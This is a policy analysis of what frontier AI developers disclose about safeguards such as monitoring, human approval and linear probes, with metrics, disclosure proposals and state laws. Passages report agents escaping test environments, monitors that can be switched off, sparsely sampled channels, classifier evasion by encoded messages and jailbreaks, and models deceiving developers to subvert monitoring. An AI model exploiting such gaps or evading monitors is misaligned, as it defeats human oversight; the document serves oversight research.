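# Reporting Frontier AI Safeguards: What Disclosures About Monitoring, Human Oversight and Linear Probes Can Show Outsiders

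## What is a safeguard report, and what would count as assurance?

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, publish accounts of how they try to keep these models from causing serious harm, and file others confidentially with regulators. Many of the measures they describe are safeguards, such as automated monitoring of what a model does, rules that a person must approve certain actions, and classifiers that block dangerous requests. Outsiders can rarely inspect these safeguards, so they depend on what the developers report. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison in the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, reports that all three companies described how they supervise the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) they use internally in the four months to the end of October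 2026. They did so after incidents in which agents had got out of their test environments.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a typical example of safeguard reporting in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It wrote that it had expanded its offline monitoring, meaning automated review of an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out, "to cover most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". Readers learn that such a system exists and covers more than before. They don't learn what share of activity "most" means, or whether Anthropic counts it in agents, employees or words of output. They also don't learn which forms of use remain unmonitored, which matters a good deal if those have the widest access to company systems. The sentence also omits how often the monitor catches harmful actions, how many harmless ones it flags,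 how soon a person looks at a flag, and whether an agent, or an employee in a hurry, can switch the monitor off.

Anthropic's much longer risk report of the same month gives some of the missing details. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, the company's monitors examine some kinds of internal traffic in full and others at rates as low as 0.2% or 0.02%. Anthropic also concedes in the report that simple ways of disabling the monitoring exist, and describes them only in an unpublished version. But the report covers the period to mid-July, before the expansion that the post announces, so readers cannot combine the two to work out how much the monitors examine now.

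### Alignment practices and safeguards

A safety mitigation is any measure meant to reduce the risk from a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) divides mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how the model behaves, and safeguards, which catch specific violations by hostile users or by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend). For example, training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is an alignment practice, while a second program that reads the conversation and cuts it off is a safeguard, which can still work when the training has failed.

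The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry association's report on its members' practice, uses a finer grouping. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to appropriate goals when it acts on its own. Detection and intervention uses automated methods to spot worrying use and respond to it. Access control determines who may use a model and which outside systems the model can reach. Supporting ecosystem measures help governments and other organisations defend themselves.

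Output monitoring, the automated review of what a model writes and does, falls under detection and intervention. So do linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as harmful intent from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations (the numbers it produces while processing text). Human approval of a model's actions has no group of its own but is closest to access control, where the Forum places model permissions. It also depends on how a company organises its staff, and the Forum excludes risk governance and safety culture from its scope.

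Developers add safeguards because alignment training alone is easy to undo or bypass. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid a model's alignment training. It notes that users can also get around a trained refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. Readers therefore learn little from a description of good training about what happens once someone has defeated it.

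### Public products, internal use and the source of the harm

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for instance to write code, run experiments or generate training data. Charnock and colleagues include models that are also public products if they do privileged work, because a definition limited to models that only the company can use would miss many that interact with its core systems. Outsiders can test a public product before release and watch it afterwards, but for internal use they rely mainly on what the developer tells them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on what outside evaluators could examine, adds that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than public ones.

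Harm can come from a person who misuses the model or from the model itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour for internal deployment. For external deployment, it aims to protect against both misuse and misalignment.

A safeguard's task depends on its setting. A classifier that looks for signs of weapons work in conversations with a public product needs testing against persistent attackers, because users can rephrase and retry as often as they like. It also has to act before the user receives the answer, because a reviewer cannot take the answer back later. A monitor on internal coding agents has to detect one act of sabotage among thousands of ordinary steps, perhaps by an agent that can tell it is being observed. Review after the fact is more useful here, since engineers can often reverse a bad change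 to code, though they cannot reverse the theft of a model's weights, the files that constitute the model.

The two distinctions are independent. An employee can misuse an internal model, and a public agent can damage a customer's files even if the customer meant no harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), published by the policy institute IAPS, recommends that developers report insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, separately from misbehaviour by AI systems. This is sensible because a log of which employees used a model is good evidence about insiders but weak evidence about the model.

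### The documents

Companies describe their safeguards in several kinds of document, and each kind leaves something out. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what protections it will apply. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. All twelve frameworks included commitments on deployment mitigations, and nine included conditions for halting deployment plans. These are statements of intent, so readers need other documents to learn whether the companies acted on them.

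A system card accompanies the release of a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. One card from Anthropic, for example, has chapters on malicious use of agents and on the model's alignment. Much of the evidence in such a card concerns the model's own behaviour, so a good result may provide no evidence about how well the model is monitored. Because cards are tied to releases, Charnock and colleagues point out, internal uses with no direct link to a new model, such as continuing research, may go unreported.

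A periodic risk report is not tied to that schedule. Anthropic's February 2026 report is about a hundred pages long. Its appendices cover offline monitoring of internal coding agents and checks of proposed code changes, and one appendix is entirely redacted. IAPS proposes that developers write such a report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in it that the model is safe to deploy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also recommends that each report present the strongest counterarguments to its safety conclusions.

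A confidential filing goes to a regulator and can include details that would help an attacker if they became public. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A third-party report comes from an assessor outside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one part of Anthropic's February report, draws on published material and a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review of the report. A third-party report gives readers a second judgement, but they still cannot see all the evidence behind it.

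Developers also describe safeguards in posts on their own websites, published when they choose. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers. It also covers simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to defeat the system).

### Coverage, recall and false positives

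Three figures describe a detector. Coverage is the share of model activity that the detector examines. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The invented counts below illustrate all three for a company whose agents produce 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) in a month.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
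|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 8 | 500 | 508 |
| Examined, not flagged | 2 | 49,490 | 49,492 |
| Not examined | 10 | 49,990 | 50,000 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The detector examines 50,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, so coverage is 50%. Among those, it flags 8 of 10 harmful transcripts, a recall of 80%, and 500 of 49,990 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. A company could publish the 80% in good faith, but the safeguard as a whole catches only 8 of the 20 harmful transcripts, or 40%, because half of them never reach the detector. If harmful activity were concentrated in the unexamined half, so that the detector examined only 2 of the 20 harmful transcripts, it would catch one or two. Because harmful transcripts are so rare, even a 1% false-positive rate means that reviewers must read 508 flagged transcripts to find 8 harmful ones.

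A developer can raise a detector's recall by setting it to flag more readily, but this also causes more false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI made this choice for the first layer of its monitoring. The probes in that layer flag liberally, and later layers use more computation to examine what the probes flag.

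In real traffic nobody knows how many harmful transcripts the detector missed, so the developer has to estimate recall. One method is to feed the system synthetic attacks, which are constructed records of harmful behaviour, and count how many it flags. Another is to recheck a random sample of what the detector let through. OpenAI rechecks 5% of the activity that passes its probes. However, the synthetic attacks may not resemble real ones, and a small sample may contain no harmful cases.

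### Four questions

External assurance is justified confidence, among people outside the company, that a safety claim is true. For a safeguard, it depends on whether the safeguard exists, whether it covers the relevant activity, whether it works, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A report may show only that the safeguard exists.

Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful about disclosure. They argue that information about safeguards and their strength gives outsiders assurance, and that developers have little incentive to mislead because a published statement is a record that regulators can later use against them. They also concede that outsiders may find a report hard to verify. The prospect of being held to a published record gives developers some reason to avoid false statements, but much less reason to avoid true ones that leave out the figures. Anthropic's sentence about "most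 other forms" of use may well be an example of the latter.

A safeguard can exist and still leave a lot of traffic uncovered. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it had such classifiers. Incident counts also depend on coverage, because a company that monitors less will, other things equal, have fewer incidents to report. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI agents, cites as an example OpenAI monitors that examined 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and it treats the published cases as a known undercount.

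Whether a safeguard works depends on every step from the model's action to a human response. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, found that Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts survived later filters and reached a person. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Even when a detector works well, the response can be slow. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to staff operate only during business hours.

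The last question calls for a judgement about the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum says this depends on where and how a company deploys the model and on the wider risk landscape. A detection rate is therefore not enough, and a developer has to argue from the figures to the conclusion, as in a safety case. The conclusion may also rest on something other than the safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR reviewed the report in October and, according to Diario TI, concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. If so, the rating is poor evidence that the monitoring is adequate, and it could change with a more capable model even if the monitoring stayed the same.

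## What can developers disclose about safeguards, and what are the risks of disclosing it?

A developer can disclose that a safeguard exists, how it works or how well it did in tests. It can also give outsiders access to the safeguard itself, for example by letting a tester query a classifier directly. Each step gives outsiders more evidence for judging the safeguard, but also more information that an attacker could use to evade it, so proposals for disclosure have to specify who should receive the information as well as what it should contain.

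Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions, in four categories, that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The capability questions cover how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, how it scores on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, where its abilities differ from those of public models, and what share of the company's internal inference compute it uses. The usage questions cover which tasks the model does, how long it typically works without steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the frontier training pipeline are reviewed by a human expert. The governance questions cover prohibited uses, rules for employees, who has access, how the company revises its practices, and which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond to them.

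Developers should state which safety mitigations they use, such as output monitoring, human-in-the-loop requirements (rules that a person must approve, review or be able to stop certain actions), interaction logs and probes. They should explain how they stress-tested these safeguards, for instance whether they tried to get the model to consistently fool its monitors. They should also report the model's scores on tests of misalignment and of monitorability, which is roughly how easily a monitor can follow what the model is doing.

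The questions on the list ask for few figures about safeguards. Only the one on the training pipeline asks how much activity a safeguard examines, and none asks for recall or a false-positive rate, though a full answer about stress tests would probably include recall.

Charnock and colleagues accept that answering everything has costs, so they put four disclosures first, chosen for large benefits and small burdens:

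- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and its planned responses
- how the capabilities of internal models diverge from those of public ones
- which safety mitigations are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods

This shorter list omits the question about stress tests, so a developer could answer all four questions in full and still leave readers unable to tell whether any of its safeguards works. The figure for human review comes closest to showing this, because it measures the coverage of one important safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could also count the defects reviewers find, which would be some evidence of how good the review is. But they add that such data could expose gaps in oversight and may belong in private summaries to regulators.

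Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while a trigger brings important changes to light earlier but lets the developer decide what counts as significant. For a firmer definition of a significant change, they point to the IAPS proposal that developers update a report when something invalidates the previous safety case. Developers could then mostly reaffirm their last report each quarter if a system's risks had hardly changed. They would still have to report new privileged uses, even if they thought the existing safety case covered them. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies might rush their reports or file them improperly if triggers were frequent.

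More frequent reports would help little if they contained only lists. If reports had been required every 90 days, at least three would have been due while Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were missing its contractors' traffic, but lists alone would not have revealed the gap.

### Does naming a safeguard provide assurance?

According to Charnock and colleagues, when developers disclose how strong their safeguards are and give specific examples, such as output monitoring, human-in-the-loop requirements and linear probes, the main benefit is to assure outsiders that their mitigations are adequate. They argue that disclosing stress tests gives further assurance that the mitigations remain effective.

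This claim is plausible for information about how strong safeguards are, but much less plausible for the examples. If a company reports only that it uses linear probes, outsiders can't tell whether it runs them on all of its agents' work or on 1% of it, or whether the probes catch most sabotage or very little.

A bare list has some uses. If one company lists monitoring of internal agents and a competitor doesn't, regulators and journalists can ask the competitor why. Charnock and colleagues also expect companies to improve their practices to look "best in class", and cite research in which employees worked better when they anticipated an audit. These are reasons to think disclosure improves safeguards over time, which is a different benefit from assurance about a company's current safeguards.

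Charnock and colleagues name verification as a limitation of their proposal. Without access to internal models and the systems around them, outsiders can confirm little beyond what the developer chose to disclose, and a developer could understate its risks. They mention METR's recent examination of internal models at four companies as one remedy. They also rely on the written record to deter misleading reports, but this works better for precise statements than for vague ones. If a company writes that it monitors 95% of its agents' traffic, a later investigation can prove it wrong, whereas a statement that it uses output monitoring would be false only if it had none.

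### Three levels of disclosure to evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) offers a finer scale. It sorts what a company might tell outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities before release, into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. The table below condenses this scheme. Dual-use information has both harmless and harmful applications, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

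| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; areas covered by safety training; specification of intended behaviour | Share of dual-use data; estimate of how much got past the filters | Full composition; how the company selects, filters and generates data; controlled searches of the datasets |
| Deployment configuration | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools, data access and text generation | Design of the agent scaffolding, including how it filters outside sources |
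| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports; transcripts of red-teaming; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards; types of incident tracked; known vulnerabilities | Classification metrics; thresholds; design of filters and monitors; performance figures | Direct access to classifiers; the data used to train refusals, including attack prompts; internal measures such as staff access rules |

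A company that cares more about limiting exposure than about giving assurance would choose minimal disclosure. One that weighs the two equally would choose substantial disclosure. One that puts assurance first, or can control the risks of sharing, would choose comprehensive disclosure.

A list of safeguards, which is one of the four priorities for internal models, counts as minimal disclosure on this scale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that it gives evaluators a general understanding of a company's approach. To find gaps or verify that monitoring is robust, evaluators need figures such as recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), which count as substantial disclosure.

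The paper's recommendations reflect this. It sets out three access levels, each combining information, access to the model and time for testing. It describes the lowest as having "minimal information", but even that level includes classification metrics, performance figures and the design of filters and monitors. This is because, on the authors' reading, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluators to assess how effective the mitigations are, and they can't do this from a list of mitigations.

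The paper is less consistent about filter thresholds, the scores at which a filter acts. Its overview of the levels places thresholds under substantial disclosure, but its discussion of safety mitigations and its highest access level place them under comprehensive disclosure. Thresholds are hard to place because an evaluator can learn from them how a company traded missed attacks against false alarms, but an attacker can also learn how suspicious a request may look before the filter blocks it.

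None of the levels explicitly includes coverage, perhaps because they were designed with filters in mind that check every request to a public product. The omission matters for internal agents, because Anthropic's monitors sample some of their traffic at a rate of 0.02%. An evaluator could receive a high recall figure for such a monitor without learning that it examines only one item in 5,000.

The paper also points out that extra information is less useful when evaluators have little time to test. It interprets the Code of Practice as calling for at least 20 business days in most cases, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

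### Who should receive what

Both papers propose giving the public a summary, or nothing, and sending the details to regulators or chosen evaluators. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had already developed a version of this idea, in which the type of information determines who receives it. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors also worked, so the scheme accounts for developers' concerns.

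Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, such as the design of a model in training and the computing power it uses. Information about risks, harms and mitigations would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. It would include detailed accounts of alignment techniques, safeguards and monitoring procedures, as well as cases in which the company's procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. Those cases are probably the most useful part for judging a company's safeguards, but a list of the safeguards would omit them.

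Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to join. Governments would need secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and independence from the companies. Kolt and colleagues say governments still have to develop this combination.

The types of information overlap. An alignment technique reduces risk, but it may also make a model more capable and so more valuable to a competitor, and the scheme leaves open who should learn about it. The scheme does not include the general public among the recipients. Officials could therefore have good grounds for confidence in a safeguard, while ordinary readers would have to rely on the officials' judgement.

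### Help for people who want to evade safeguards

Security is the objection to disclosure that is most specific to safeguards. A detailed account of a monitor may help a hostile user, a dishonest employee or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the kind of mitigation. A description of an internal monitor might reveal a specific weakness, but a description of alignment training generally will not. They recommend that developers publish high-level or redacted accounts and share the sensitive documents with trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors use in other industries.

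They also have evidence that outside scrutiny strengthens safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers got past the classifiers using encoded messages, instructions hidden in other text and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many harmful requests. The companies then used the findings to improve the classifiers. In each case the details went to a few skilled people who had agreed to help, so the examples support confidential access but are little evidence about the effects of publication.

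Developers can name their safeguards with little risk, because attackers will already assume that a frontier developer monitors its models and will gain little from confirmation. Many overall results also carry little risk. An attacker who reads that a monitor catches 80% of synthetic attacks does not learn which attacks it misses. Figures for particular kinds of traffic are riskier to disclose, because an employee or agent who learns that one channel is almost unmonitored knows where to misbehave. Even so, Anthropic has published some very low sampling rates, which suggests that companies can disclose more of these figures than most of them do.

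Developers can disclose thresholds, known weaknesses and ways to switch a monitor off confidentially instead of publicly, but this still carries risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluators could leak or misuse what they learn, and that those who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises. These measures make leaks less likely, but the public still has to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

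### Trade secrets

Developers may also fear that competitors will learn from their reports. Charnock and colleagues take this concern seriously for information about capabilities and usage. The share of computing that goes to internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and a list of tasks could give competitors ideas. News that one company had shifted much of its computing to internal research might even lead others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries or normalised figures, delay publication where timing is sensitive, and give the rest to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

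This objection is weaker than it seems when applied to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues name security and reputation as risks of disclosing safety mitigations, but do not mention trade secrets. The figures outsiders most need are mostly percentages, and a company can publish the share of agent traffic it monitors without revealing the total volume. Recall on a set of synthetic attacks reveals little about how the company trains its models. A competitor that copied a good monitor would also make its own models safer, which is one reason Kolt and colleagues want developers to share mitigations with one another.

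Disclosure and confidentiality still conflict in some cases. To judge whether staff can keep up with a monitor's alerts, an outsider needs the number of alerts as well as the rate, but the number gives some indication of how heavily the company uses its agents. A full account of human review would also reveal where models work in the training pipeline. The company could reasonably use the confidential channel to let a regulator or assessor check the raw numbers, and publish the ratios, so that the public still sees the figures that bear most directly on safety.

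### Damage to reputation

A report that reveals weak safeguards may embarrass the company, upset customers and attract regulators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share such findings privately and that third parties agree to keep their reviews confidential, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. They admit that these steps can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. They think the benefit of finding weaknesses early outweighs the remaining harm, and that the law will require some disclosure of mitigations anyway.

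Kolt and colleagues propose anonymous reports. Other developers and experts would learn about a failure, but only governments would learn which developer was responsible. This could work well for lessons that apply to every developer, such as a new way to deceive a monitor. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify one from the evaluations it ran. Outsiders also can't use an anonymous report to judge a particular company.

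Neither reply answers the objection as it applies to public assurance. Outsiders want to know about safeguards partly so that they can think worse of a company whose safeguards are poor. Confidential reporting protects the company from this by withholding the information that would justify their judgement. Confidential reports may still make people safer if the regulator is competent and acts on them.

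Developers can more fairly complain that disclosure hurts the honest ones most. A company that publishes a disappointing recall figure looks worse than a competitor that publishes none, even if the competitor's monitor is worse. Kolt and colleagues list this as a coordination problem and suggest that developers commit collectively in advance. Each could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. A common reporting requirement would have a similar effect and make the figures easier to compare. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may use comparison with a competitor whose governance is weaker as a reason not to improve its own.

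### The incentive not to look

A company that must report its test results may prefer not to run the tests. Kolt and colleagues raise this worry about legal duties to disclose the results of safety tests, and Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in pressure to publish information about internal governance. The worry is especially strong for monitoring, because a company that tests its monitor against weak synthetic attacks will report high recall.

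Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are legal provisions that protect a company from liability for what it reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The two are compatible as long as the protection covers unfavourable findings and the penalties cover false statements. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of looking for weaknesses, although finding them could still damage the company's reputation. The penalties don't address missing tests, because a company that has hardly searched for serious weaknesses can accurately report that it knows of none.

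Confidential reporting helps somewhat, since a company has less to fear from bad news if only a regulator reads it. But the regulator may still order changes or delay a launch, so the company has some reason not to investigate. Charnock and colleagues, writing about usage, reply that finding problems early is in a developer's own interest because it can fix them before they grow. This is true of a company that plans for the long term, but less clearly so of one racing to release a model.

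If reports had to describe how developers stress-tested their safeguards, as well as the results, a company that had not tested its safeguards would have to admit it. Readers would want to know how many attacks the testers tried, how long they worked, what they knew about the monitor and whether they came from outside the company. These details reveal little about particular weaknesses, so developers could publish most of them. They would let readers distinguish a monitor that survived a serious attack from one that nobody had attacked. They would not settle whether the tests were good enough, and a company could still choose lenient testers.

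### What companies disclose now

Developers already partly answer some of the fifteen questions. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that it allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before it made Claude Mythos Preview widely available to staff. How much companies disclose overall is harder to establish, because the available comparisons grade company documents in general without separating out safeguards on internal models.

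*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

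For safeguards against misuse, no company scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none offered proof that its safeguards would meet the targets it did set. Only OpenAI and G42 described any process for outsiders to verify that these safeguards were sufficient, and both left it to their own discretion. Readers of a framework cannot later tell whether the company met its standard if the standard contains no number to compare with the results.

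These grades measure written commitments, not practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong safeguards but sparse documents would score badly, and that a company that makes detailed promises might not keep them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card (a document like a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The grades are also becoming outdated. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

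The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a more recent and broader comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public documents and survey answers, and seven experts then graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Earlier editions appeared in July and December 2025. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time for the December edition, so the index partly measures companies' willingness to answer questions.

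Anthropic led the information-sharing domain, one of six, with a B+, the highest grade any company received in any domain. Two other companies received a B-, and the remaining six a D+ or lower, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The leading developers thus disclose much more than the others. Much like SaferAI, the reviewers complained that these developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits.

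The index is a limited guide to safeguards. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents with escaped agents and the reports that followed them. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the published grades are averages. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The B+ also does not show that Anthropic discloses enough about its monitors. The Future of Life Institute counts among the company's strengths that it publishes its model specifications and system prompts, which describe how its models should behave and the standing instructions they receive. These documents do not show how often Anthropic's monitors would notice a model behaving differently.

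## What must developers report by law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must describe their safeguards and keep to the description, but they don't have to publish or file any figure for coverage, recall or false positives. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, which companies can meet by following a code of practice. The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements.

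| | Confidential filings | What the public sees | Incident deadline | Evidence that safeguards work | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally quarterly | Framework; report with each new model | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but with a more detailed framework | 72 hours | Not required, though the regulator can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
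| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours | Auditor checks compliance from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Framework; model report | Summaries, where needed to address risk | 2 to 15 days | Required in the model report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None from developers | Criteria for auditors; registry of auditors | None | Not required | None for developers |
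| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Access to models up to 30 days before release | Nothing | None | Unpublished | None |

The three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws mainly address whether safeguards exist, which is one of the four questions in the opening section. They partly address whether safeguards work, because a developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, and how much risk remains, because it must summarise its own risk assessments. They do not require developers to report how much activity a safeguard covers. Only the EU code calls for evidence that mitigations work and a justification of the remaining risk, and most of this goes to a regulator.

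### Published frameworks and release reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers can therefore leave safeguards against lesser harms out of their reports under the act.

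Large developers must publish a framework on their websites. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI legislation, lists ten topics for it. Four of them bear directly on safeguards, and the developer has to describe how it approaches each:

- applying mitigations to catastrophic risks
- reviewing whether mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
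- using third parties to assess how effective the mitigations are
- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The review of adequacy is the requirement closest to a test of whether safeguards work, and it covers internal use as well as release. However, the developer sets its own standard of adequacy and has to publish only its approach to the review, not the findings. The wording on third parties is just as loose, so a developer that gave outsiders a very small role could arguably comply by disclosing that role.

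California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This gives outsiders a reason to take specific promises seriously, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid making them. Stelling and colleagues found hardly any measurable targets for safeguards in the frameworks they graded in 2025, so the law mostly makes vague commitments binding. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

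A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and "other steps" it took under its framework. The act doesn't require a separate section on safeguards, and a system card that contains the required information is enough. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

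New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended act closely tracks California's SB 53. One difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed topics. This seems to require more than SB 53, which asks a developer to describe its approach, but the regulator and the courts will have to decide how much more.

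The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (the Assembly text of the amendment) also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. This difference may turn out to be more important, because the office could perhaps require developers to report how much internal traffic their monitors examine without a new law.

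### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, but the regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

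These filings cover internal deployments, the setting that outsiders see least. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what developers should disclose about them. A developer could summarise an assessment in a page, conclude that the risk is low, and never mention how its monitors performed. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the act does not require it to review the summaries or expressly allow it to demand the full assessments.

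The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request in any of the three states. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's act allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries, so a federal agency with more technical staff might never see the summaries.

Information can also come from employees. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs a monitor would probably qualify, and would know whether the company's account of it is accurate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

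### Incidents

A "critical safety incident" in California or New York can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

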